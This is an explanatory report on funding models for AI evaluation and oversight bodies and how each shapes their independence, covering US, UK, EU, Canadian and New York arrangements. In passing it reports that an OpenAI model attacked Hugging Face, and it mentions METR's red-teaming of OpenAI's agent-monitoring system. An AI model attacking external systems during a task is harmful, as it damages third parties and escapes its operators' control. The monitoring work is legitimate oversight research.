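# Funding structures and the independence of AI evaluation and oversight bodies

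## The bodies, their sources of money and what independence means

AI evaluation and oversight bodies are organisations outside AI companies that test AI systems, review how the companies manage risk, or summarise the evidence on what AI can do and what harm it might cause. Governments and companies use their findings to decide whether a model is safe enough to release and what rules should apply to it. The bodies' money for staff and computing may come from a legislature, from the industry through a charge or a shared fund, from the company being evaluated, from donors, or from states that choose to contribute. Each arrangement gives someone a way to put pressure on the body's work. The debate over funding is mostly about whose pressure is least dangerous and whether rules can limit it.

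AI companies also test their own models, and in some ways they are better placed to do it. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA judged internal evaluations more mature and robust than independent ones, and noted that companies have easier access to the relevant material. It also warned that companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would, and said that public trust in the results depends on independence. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives another reason for wanting outside evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the material and report their conclusions.

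### Three kinds of body

Some of these bodies are government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a unit of the science ministry. AISI tests frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time), often before their release. It describes an evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. Officials use the results to judge risks to national security and the public, and developers use them to fix weaknesses. The US counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, then became CAISI and, in 2026, CAISSI.

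Third-party evaluators are organisations outside both the developer and the government, although some writers use the phrase for government institutes too. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, systems that carry out long computer tasks on their own. METR's *Updates* for 22 September to 22 October 2026 include a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, testimony to the US Senate, and a three-week attempt, with a researcher from Redwood Research, to find weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. METR's readers are developers, legislators and regulators, including the European AI Office, which METR advises under contract.

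International panels usually don't run tests. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, for example, assesses existing research and reports to member states once a year. The General Assembly set up the panel of 40 experts in 2025.

Investors also read evaluations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists benchmark scores and incident histories among the things that guide where funders put their capital, so a lot of a developer's money can depend on an evaluator's result. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the field in January 2026 consisted of a few specialised private organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies, and only a few developers took part, all voluntarily. In a market that small, losing one client or donor can matter a lot to an evaluator.

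### Five sources of money

An appropriation is money that a legislature grants a public body from general taxation, usually for one year. Government institutes live mainly on appropriations.

The industry can pay collectively through a levy or a pooled fund. A levy is a compulsory charge on the industry to fund its oversight, and is not tied to any one evaluation. A company pays a user fee, by contrast, to a regulator for a particular service, such as reviewing an application to sell a drug. A pooled fund, which may be voluntary to join, collects money from several payers, and its managers choose the evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposed such a fund for frontier AI companies, on the ground that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support the work.

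In developer-paid evaluation, an AI company chooses and pays its own evaluator. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

Philanthropic money comes from foundations and individuals, and it funds METR. International bodies can receive voluntary contributions, which states or other donors choose to give and can stop giving. They can also receive assessed contributions, which are the shares of the budget that member states must pay.

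The table gives the usual terms, but individual statutes, contracts and grants differ from them. Levies and pooled funds have separate rows because they end in very different ways.

| Source | Who decides the amount | Who can stop it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | The legislature, usually starting from the government's proposal | The legislature; sometimes the executive, by withholding or redirecting money | Usually at the next annual budget |
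| Levy | The legislature, or a regulator acting under a statute | The legislature, by changing the law | Slowly, often over a year or more |
| Pooled fund | The contributors, often by an agreed formula | Any contributor, for its own share, where joining is voluntary | When its commitment runs out |
| Developer payment | The developer and the evaluator, by contract | The developer | At the end of the contract, or earlier with notice |
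| Philanthropy | The donor | The donor | At the end of the grant, often after one to three years |
| Voluntary state contribution | Each contributing state | Each contributing state, for its own share | At the end of its pledge, often within a year |

A funder's influence depends on its share of a body's income as well as on how quickly it can withdraw. An annual appropriation may be no easier to stop than a one-year grant, but it often makes up nearly all of a public body's income. An evaluator with ten equal donors loses only a tenth of its budget when one leaves. The share of an evaluator's income that comes from one payer is called fee dependence. A contract that a ten-person evaluator could not afford to lose would be a very small share of income for a firm the size of Accenture.

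### Independence from whom?

"Independent" has a clear meaning only when the other party is named. A body may be independent of the developer, the government or its donors, and it can be independent of one while still depending on another.

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It therefore does not depend on developers for money, but it makes heavy use of free tokens (the units in which companies meter the use of a model). Its supporters include the UK's AISI, and most of its income depends on the continued goodwill of donors. No developer funds the AISI, but it answers to ministers.

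Definitions of independence tend to consider only an evaluator's ties to the company it evaluates. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in that company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Read strictly, the operational condition is very hard to meet, because outsiders cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's help. The equity condition doesn't cover investments in the wider industry. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, discloses in *Support us* that it invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. Such a holding gives an organisation an interest in the whole industry's fortunes, whichever company it is examining. Third-party evaluators have proposed their own minimum conditions. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, these cover access to models, contingent pay, and recusal,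 which means standing aside when one has an interest in a case.

Critics of the evaluators often object to ties with groups other than AI companies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement of donors and researchers, many of whom regard advanced AI as a grave danger. Refusing company money does not address this criticism. Donors can also have financial ties to developers. The Next Web argued that scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on AI companies' valuations, because those valuations add to the fortunes that fund it.

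A body that is independent in law may not be independent in practice. A statute can declare it independent, fix its leader's term and bar ministers from giving it orders without ensuring that it works freely. In a 1992 study of central banks, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti scored each bank's statute for independence and counted how often its governor changed. Stronger legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the turnover of governors was a better guide to inflation.

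The same gap already exists in AI law. An Illinois statute, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent ..." (quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). The law describes the audit as independent, but the developer retains the auditor. A body can also be more independent in practice than in law. A unit inside a ministry has little legal protection, but ministers may leave it alone for years.

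### How a payer can act, and what needs no payment

A payer can influence an evaluator through four channels. The most obvious is renewal. A payer who can decline to renew funding does not need to give instructions, because the evaluator can guess which findings would make the next contract or grant less likely. The more the evaluator depends on the payer's fees, the more this guess influences it.

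The size of an evaluator's budget has a slower effect. It determines how many people the evaluator can hire, and so how many models it can examine and how thoroughly. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that fundraising limits METR's recruiting to some degree, given the salaries that AI companies offer. Whoever pays an evaluator could weaken it by keeping its budget small, without objecting to any of its findings.

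Earmarking restricts money to a stated purpose. For example, Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donors' giving, granted the EvalEval Coalition $63,000 for a public dashboard of evaluation results. The coalition had already built a common format for those results. The recipient gets a project it wants, and the donor knows what the money buys. But an organisation that runs mostly on earmarked grants has little money left to study questions its donors didn't think of.

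In-kind support is help other than money, such as free computing, model access or office space, and is easy to overlook because it never appears as income. Barnes listed free model access among METR's conflicting incentives and noted that several companies provide it for research even when METR is not running a particular evaluation. When Anthropic took six METR staff into its offices in October 2026, it provided company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If a developer withdraws this support, an evaluator's work can become much harder, even if the evaluator takes no cash from that developer.

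Other powers over these bodies do not depend on funding, so funding reform alone would not change them. For example, ministers usually have the power to appoint a government institute's leaders, whoever finances it.

Developers also have the power to grant access. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier AI companies, says developers may bring in outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, and that this should reflect the risk and the assessors' qualifications. This leaves the timing and depth to the developer. OpenAI's programme of November 2026, for example, placed staff from four organisations inside the company as "embedded assessors", each with a set scope. One of the four, Apollo Research, must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it without prior approval (NPR, *OpenAI announces new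 AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Control of publication may be the strongest of these powers. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR exercised its right to disclose that redactions had occurred and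 whether its findings relied on the redacted material. Readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust, and this did not result from any payment by Anthropic to METR. Redaction rights don't always have this much effect. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

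### What the public record shows about who pays

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), gives the best available overview of funding across the field. It draws on system cards, which are documents that developers publish about a model, usually at release, describing its capabilities, risks, testing and safeguards. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) describes these cards as part of how a model becomes publicly accountable, even when the evidence that mattered most to the decision is not public.

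Researchers traced every evaluation in 75 public system cards to the organisation that performed it and to that organisation's funders. They mapped 519 evaluations, or about seven per card. Developers performed 68% of them internally, which leaves roughly two per card for outsiders. The same few outside evaluators recur across developers, and in some cases a developer funds the evaluator that helps to assess it. The outside evaluators' money comes largely from the same small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

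To test whether that concentration was real, the researchers compared it with what chance would produce. Even if funding links were assigned at random, a few funders would end up with more than their share. Repeating the random assignment many times gives the range of concentration that luck can explain. The observed concentration was significantly greater than chance would produce. This is a fairly modest result, since funders differ enormously in wealth and only some of them care about testing AI, so an even spread was never likely. It establishes that a few funders matter to many evaluations, but not that those funders altered any of them.

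The map also covers only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so it misses private contracts and confidential donations. Disclosure in this field is patchy. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems and found that many omitted basic context about the auditor. It's hard to say how the missing money would change the result. The true concentration would be higher if the money came from the same few sources, and lower if it came from sources nobody has listed. Developers also choose which evaluations to cite in their cards, so outside work they leave out does not count.

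Whether these funding arrangements are a problem depends on how payers use their position. A payer might change findings, so that an evaluator reports less risk than it would have under another payer. It might leave findings alone but set the agenda, so that some dangers get close study and others get none. A new government might also close the body or cut it to a size at which it can do little. AI evaluation is too young to have much of a record on any of these, and most of the evidence comes from fields that have had the problem for longer, such as drug regulation, credit rating, environmental audit and bank supervision.

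## The case for public appropriations

Supporters of public funding see the testing of advanced AI as ordinary government work, much like setting measurement standards or guarding weapons secrets. In April 2026, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations, including Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Workday, wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee (ARI, 2026). They asked for more money for NIST, the standards agency that houses the US government's AI testing centre. They called NIST "trusted and impartial" and cited its century of work on technical standards across many industries.

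A private evaluator answers to its clients or donors, while the publicly funded NIST, which houses the US centre, answers to elected politicians, whom voters can replace. Because the centre has no clients, developers can't punish it for a harsh finding by giving their next contract to a more lenient evaluator.

Developers would still have other kinds of influence, though. Representative Ted Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would establish the centre in law without giving it the power to make companies share data. It would also require the centre to use computing and other resources from industry where appropriate. An institute set up this way would take no fees from developers, but it would need their voluntary cooperation for much of its testing.

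Some tests need knowledge that only governments hold. To judge whether a model's answer about nuclear weapon design is dangerous, a tester has to know whether the answer is correct, and the correct answer is classified. Anthropic therefore let specialists at the US National Nuclear Security Administration test Claude, starting in 2024. A private evaluator without cleared staff couldn't have done that job. NIST intends its own centre to do similar work. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists testing for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and analysis of the most advanced Chinese models.

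The results of publicly funded work can also belong to everyone. US law excludes federal employees' work from copyright, and the UK's AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. Safety findings help companies, regulators and users who paid nothing for them, so each private funder has a reason to let others pay. Taxation avoids that problem, but it doesn't guarantee that the results will be published. ABC News (2026) reported in November that the US centre had stopped publishing its research.

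Legislators of both parties and the White House say the centre needs more money. At a House hearing in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, said it could "certainly benefit from more resources". FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said it needs close to $100 million a year. Obernolte cited OpenAI's disclosure, made that week, that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kratsios was mainly worried about recruitment. Skilled testers can easily earn more in private companies, so he wants the centre to be able to attract them for "tours of duty" in government.

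### How Congress pays for the US centre

Congress normally sets up and funds a federal programme in two steps. An authorising law creates the programme, sets out its duties and permits spending up to a stated amount. An appropriation then supplies the money. Different committees write the two laws, and the amounts can differ widely. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, for example, authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion.

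The US centre has been funded without its own authorising law. The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. According to FedScoop, it received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. Its budget stayed flat while the models it tests became far more capable.

The wording of the 2026 appropriation matters as much as the amount. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion. An explanatory statement attached to the law, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, required NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement, with "up to $10,000,000" of that for expanding the work through the centre, then called CAISI. Because the $10 million was a ceiling, NIST could have spent only $2 million on the centre and still have complied.

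The same agreement makes it hard to go above the ceiling. Agencies have to send Congress a spending plan within 45 days, and they need the committees' approval to cut a listed programme or move its money. If a developer releases three important models in one month, NIST can't shift $20 million from its other laboratories to test them without that approval. It does have some flexibility, because other NIST staff can work on AI with the remaining $45 million. Gates and Szakal also put the centre's own 2026 budget at $11 million, slightly over the ceiling. The extra may be base funding, since the $10 million was for expansion.

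An explanatory statement also protects a programme less than the law itself does. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the US Supreme Court considered the Indian Health Service's closure of a programme for disabled Native American children. Congressional committees had mentioned the programme in their reports for years, but Congress had never written it into an appropriation. The Court held that the agency could decide how to spend a lump sum.

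NIST's budget for fiscal 2027 contains a good example of the stronger kind of protection. The administration proposed to end the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a national network that helps small manufacturers, but the House Appropriations Committee kept the partnership's $175 million in the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026). The bill also reserves $274.6 million of NIST's research money for local projects. Its paragraphs on NIST don't mention the AI centre, so any figure for the centre would have to come from the accompanying report. The partnership has lasted partly because of the wording, but also because it has sites around the country and legislators like to defend money that their constituents receive.

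### Fiscal 2027 and the stopgap

The administration asked for $27 million for the centre for fiscal 2027, an increase of about $16 million, and for 34 new AI posts at NIST, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Gates and Szakal put the request at $28 million, probably because they also count about $0.9 million of routine adjustments.

The AI centre would grow inside a shrinking agency. Excluding one-off local projects, NIST's laboratories had $843.9 million in fiscal 2026. The administration asked for $729.2 million, and the House committee's version provides $725.4 million. The administration would also cut NIST's quantum work by $28 million and its biotechnology work by $19 million. The AI centre is therefore competing with the rest of NIST for money, and scientists whose work is cut could reasonably question that choice.

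None of the increase had arrived by early December 2026. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October, but Congress hadn't finished the 12 annual appropriations bills. The House had cleared a stopgap on 1 September to keep the government running until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release the text of its bill covering NIST until 12 November. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and no separate figure for the centre.

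Another stopgap was the most likely outcome. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the committee, expected one lasting until February or March, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). Without one, federal agencies would face their third funding lapse of the year. A stopgap normally keeps spending at existing levels and leaves out new programmes (Rosenberg, 2026, *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding*). The White House can request exceptions, and the notable ones Rosenberg lists include missile defence, submarines, wildfires and the return to the Moon. The AI centre isn't among them, so it will probably spend about half of fiscal 2027 on roughly its 2026 budget.

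The year before was similar. The two chambers passed the fiscal 2026 money in January, more than three months into the year, after a record shutdown. A centre that wants to hire people away from AI companies doesn't know its budget until well into the year. The House bill would let NIST carry over unspent research money from year to year, which would give the agency some reserve but wouldn't help much with a new post that nobody has yet agreed to fund.

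### Proposals to put the centre into statute

Members of Congress proposed at least three plans in 2026 to give the centre its own law, with very different funding. Lieu's April bill would authorise $10 million, only for fiscal 2027, and the section creating the centre would expire after six years.

A bill from Obernolte would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 for a federal AI security centre. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment and acknowledged that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want funding to hold up the bill. Obernolte also proposed and withdrew an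 amendment to remove the cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

The largest figure comes from the draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* gives the figure as $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. The centre would take on much more work, receiving developers' reports of serious safety incidents and licensing independent verification organisations, private bodies that would audit the largest developers. It could also pay its technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows. The sponsors published the draft to collect comments before introducing a bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American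 AI Act* (2026).

The committee vote in June appears to be as far as any of the three had got by early December 2026.

A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, because the Commerce Department could no longer do it alone, but it wouldn't guarantee funding. Lieu's bill would direct NIST to set up the centre "subject to the availability of appropriations", so Congress could stop the work by providing no money. House rules also let members object to an appropriation larger than the amount authorised by law. Authorising $20 million could therefore make it harder to appropriate $100 million later, although the House often waives these rules.

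### Longer commitments in the UK, the EU and Canada

The UK plans further ahead. In a spending review, the Treasury sets each department's budget for several years, and the department divides it among its programmes. Parliament still votes the money every year, but a government with a majority can expect to get what it asks for.

In October 2025, AISI's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, published plans that allotted AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). Even the lower figure is about eight times what Congress allowed the US centre in fiscal 2026. Unlike the US centre, AISI can plan its hiring and computing several years ahead.

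The settlement cuts AISI's budget by 9% and then freezes it at £60 million a year, so with inflation at 2% it would buy about 6% less in the fourth year than in the first. DSIT says the money is to "maintain current operations", but AISI's work is unlikely to stay the same for four years when the models it tests are improving so quickly. In the same plans, the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, rises from £184 million to £400 million.

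The amounts aren't fixed either. DSIT describes its figures as a guide. It says it may move money away from programmes that underspend, and will give lower priority to investments that don't deliver as expected. The government has also said it will hold a spending review every two years, so the next one, due in 2027, could change the later years of AISI's budget.

The EU offers a firmer legal basis. The European Commission created its AI Office by a decision in January 2024 and started it with about €46.5 million from existing programmes. The AI Act then gave the Commission powers that the UK and US institutes lack. It can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine the developers. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree to remove these powers. But the Act defines the AI Office as a function of the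 Commission, without a separate board or budget. The law requires the Commission to do the work and lets it decide, within its own budget, how many people to assign.

Canada's government launched its AI Safety Institute inside the industry ministry in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years and no founding statute. The institute gets less money each year than the US centre, but the government promised the funding for a much longer period.

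| Body | Budget | Legal basis | Length of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year | Unit of a ministry | To 2029/30, as a guide |
| US centre | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 | Unit of NIST, with no authorising law of its own | One year at a time |
| EU AI Office | About €46.5 million at the start | Commission decision, with duties under the AI Act | Lasting duties; yearly budgets within a seven-year plan that ends in 2027 |
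| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | Unit of a ministry | Five years |

### The government as the payer to please

The main objection to public funding is that it replaces commercial pressure with political pressure. A publicly funded body can feel pressure to please ministers and legislators, much as it would a client, and they have their own reasons to want AI to look safe or dangerous, or to be seen as American.

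The fiscal 2027 request gives the objection some support. About $5 million of the increase is for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". That aim is political, and a centre that wants the money has a reason to choose tests that fit it. People who ask for funding also adapt their arguments to political aims. The organisations that wrote with ARI presented safety testing partly as a way to keep America's lead in AI and carry out the administration's AI Action Plan. They may well believe that, but it was also the argument most likely to work.

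Legislators can also put pressure on an agency's agenda. At the June committee meeting, Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said the Republican majority had threatened to withdraw the bill on measuring data centres if she offered an amendment to have NIST study how the centres' energy and water use affects nearby communities. She did not offer it. Babin replied that he encouraged "robust debate" but that members shouldn't assume the committee would consider every amendment. The evidence here is about what a public agency studies and how it describes its purpose, and it does not show that a politician changed the result of an AI evaluation.

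Defenders of public funding reply that long funding settlements and founding statutes limit the funder's influence. ARIA is probably the best British example, because the 2022 act that created it bars ministers from dissolving it for ten years. AISI, which gets its money from the same department, has no such protection. In the US, Lieu's bill would require the centre to follow scientific integrity rules and to let staff and outsiders report violations anonymously. These provisions might help an employee under pressure to soften a finding, but they wouldn't do much to protect the centre from a stagnant budget.

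The US system has a different advantage, in that the President and Congress have to agree on funding. For fiscal 2026 the President asked for large cuts to science agencies. Congress gave NIST's main research account about $492 million more than he requested, by Federal Budget IQ's figures, although about $405 million of the account was for local projects. A centre funded this way can survive a hostile White House if it has support in Congress. AISI's funding is steadier, but it comes from a single government that usually controls the legislature as well. The British arrangement is not obviously safer for a body whose findings may embarrass ministers.

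Neither arrangement helps an institute much if the executive and the legislature both turn against it. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would let the US centre charge fees to the largest developers and the organisations that audit them, giving it a second source of income.

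## The case for industry levies and pooled company funds

Under the Obernolte–Trahan draft, fees would only supplement the US centre's appropriation. Other proposals would have AI companies pay for most of their own oversight through a compulsory levy or a pooled fund.

The moral argument is that whoever creates a risk should pay to control it. AI companies keep the profits from a frontier model, but an accident could harm people who have never used one. If taxpayers fund the testing, they are subsidising the companies. In other industries, companies have sometimes funded inspection themselves. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery killed someone in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs set up an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. This was the beginning of TÜV, whose inspectors now check vehicles and medical devices. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie offered this history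 as a model for AI in Tech Policy Press in July 2025.

A levy can also grow with the industry. If the US centre had received a fixed percentage of what companies spent on AI, its budget would have risen since 2024 without a vote.

Finally, a levy or pooled fund, like an appropriation, means that no company hires its own evaluator. In a comment quoted in NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US campaign group, warned that AI providers may avoid auditors who do "truly independent and rigorous audits". NTIA didn't recommend a levy, but favoured more federal support for auditors, such as research funding, data and computing.

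### How a levy is built

A legislature that wants a levy must first decide which companies are liable. A low threshold includes start-ups that can barely afford the levy, while a high one leaves a few very large companies to pay for everything. The legislature must then choose a base, the quantity that determines each company's share, and every plausible base for AI has a gap in what it covers.

| Base | Advantage | Problem |
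|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Easy to find in company accounts | A conglomerate pays for sales that have nothing to do with AI |
| Training compute | Closer to a model's capability | Developers would have to report it, and more efficient training would shrink the bill |
| Capital spending | Large, and listed companies publish it | Developers that rent their computing pay little |
| Profit | Reflects ability to pay | A developer that loses money pays nothing, however capable its models |

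The next choice is how to set the total. A legislature can fix a rate, say 0.05% of the base, and let income vary, or it can fix the overseer's budget and divide that among the companies. Only a fixed rate makes income grow automatically with the industry, but both regulators described here start from a budget.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) charges fees to the tens of thousands of financial firms it supervises and takes no money from general taxation. Its budget was about £780 million in 2025/26, and each year it consults on the budget and how to share it out. The FCA sorts firms into "fee blocks" by type of business, assigns each block a share of the total, and splits that share among the block's firms using a suitable measure of size. Fund managers, for example, pay according to the money they manage. If their block had to provide £60 million and they managed £10 trillion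 between them, the rate would be £6 for every £1 million, and a firm managing £20 billion would pay £120,000.

Parliament gave the FCA its power to charge these periodic fees, but does not vote on the total each year. The FCA hands the fines it collects to the Treasury, after deducting its enforcement costs, so it can't enlarge its budget by punishing more firms. In the US, the consumer finance bureau (CFPB) and the audit regulator (PCAOB) also get their money outside annual appropriations.

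Congress has kept more control over the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. The NRC recovers nearly all its costs from the companies it regulates, apart from some activities that Congress has excluded. Licence applicants pay a user fee, as in drug regulation, of a little over $300 for each hour that staff spend on their application. Licence holders also pay an annual fee, which covers research, rule-writing and other work that the NRC can't bill to one company. In recent years the annual fee has been a little over $5 million for each operating reactor, and annual fees have brought in more money than hourly fees.

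Congress appropriates the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget every year and so decides how much it can spend, even though fees from the nuclear industry then offset most of the cost to the Treasury. An AI institute funded this way could have companies willing to pay and still wait months into the fiscal year for Congress to approve its budget.

The NRC's history also shows why payers care about how fees are set. When a reactor closes, it stops paying its annual fee, and the remaining reactors must cover the common costs. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to keep the annual reactor fee near its 2015 level, adjusted for inflation, as far as practicable. In 2024 Congress cut the hourly rate for applicants with advanced reactor designs because the full rate was discouraging newcomers. Both laws changed who paid for the NRC's work without changing any safety finding.

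Bills can rise suddenly when a regulator divides its costs by sector. Tchetchenian (2026), in *ASIC levies surge for credit intermediaries*, reported "another sizeable jump" in what Australia's financial regulator charges businesses that arrange loans. There are perhaps half a dozen large AI developers, so one company's exit would raise the others' bills far more than it does in finance.

### New York's levy on frontier developers

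New York has already enacted an AI levy through its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which also requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

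Section 1428 of the amended text, published by the New York State Senate, requires the state to charge large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for the cost of administering the act, including indirect costs. A developer is large if it has trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without paying its share. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but are exempt from the charge.

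The levy will fund a new office called DIGIT, inside the New York State Department of Financial Services. In legislative testimony, the department said that it is also "fully funded through assessments on regulated entities", mostly banks and insurers. Extending a familiar method to a new industry probably made the charge easier to enact.

DIGIT is still very small. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that DIGIT announced its first full-time hire in September 2026, a deputy director who had been head of compliance at an AI security company. It opened registration on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

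The statute sets no budget, rate or formula. "Pro rata" normally means in proportion to something, but the legislature didn't specify what. Suppose DIGIT costs $10 million a year and four companies are liable, with revenues of $400 billion, $50 billion, $30 billion and $20 billion. Equal shares would be $2.5 million each. If the state divided the cost in proportion to total revenue, the largest company would pay $8 million and the smallest $400,000, even if the largest earned nearly all its money from advertising or retail and the smallest had the most capable model. The office can make rules to implement the act, so it can presumably choose the basis for dividing the cost.

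A vague levy formula can lead to lawsuits. The European Commission charges very large online platforms up to 0.05% of each provider's worldwide annual net income to supervise them under the Digital Services Act. Meta and TikTok challenged the way the Commission had counted users to set each company's share. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission should have set out the method in a different kind of legal act. The court left the fees in place for up to a year while the Commission corrected this. The ruling concerned procedure and did not overturn the principle of charging the companies. New York would be wise to publish its method before sending the first bills.

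The state may also have to defend its accounting. Asrow (2026), in *Statement by DFS Acting Superintendent Kaitlin Asrow*, told legislators that DIGIT would be a central body for digital safety and the governance of technology. That job is much wider than administering the RAISE Act, and AI developers owe only the cost of administering the act. The state may struggle to work out how much of a director's salary or a computer system to charge them for.

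Developers will pay for DIGIT, but New York's legislature will still control how much it can spend. The state constitution forbids spending from any state fund without an appropriation, so legislators who disliked DIGIT's work could cut its budget. This makes the arrangement closer to the NRC's than to the FCA's.

The fines are fairly low. A company that fails to register, or doesn't correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a whole year. For an unpaid levy, the office can demand an amount equal to the assessment owed. The ban on operating without paying is a much stronger sanction, if the state is willing to enforce it. The levy would probably also end if a court struck down the RAISE Act, and President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

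New York's law is a limited example of funding for evaluation because it doesn't require DIGIT to test any models or pay anyone else to do so. DIGIT will register developers, receive incident reports and summaries of companies' own risk assessments, and publish an annual report from 2028. Another bill published by the New York State Senate would add third-party checks on whether developers follow their safety frameworks, but it defines the verifier as someone a developer has "retained, contracted, or otherwise engaged". If it passed in that form, New York would have industry-funded oversight, but developers would still pay their own evaluators.

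### The AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund specifically for evaluation. Frontier AI companies would pay into the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They suggested that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI (the broad class of models that includes chatbots and coding agents), or 50 cents for every $1,000 spent on things like data centres and chips.

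They estimated that this would cost each company roughly $10 million to $50 million, about as much as a large American company pays its financial auditor. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set entry requirements for assessors, approve their methods, and rotate them so that none worked with the same company for too long. Donors could also contribute.

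Capital spending has since grown so quickly that these figures are out of date. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. At 0.05% of this combined total of about $740 billion, the four companies would pay $370 million, with $110 million from Amazon, about $103 million from Alphabet, $85 million from Microsoft and about $73 million from Meta.

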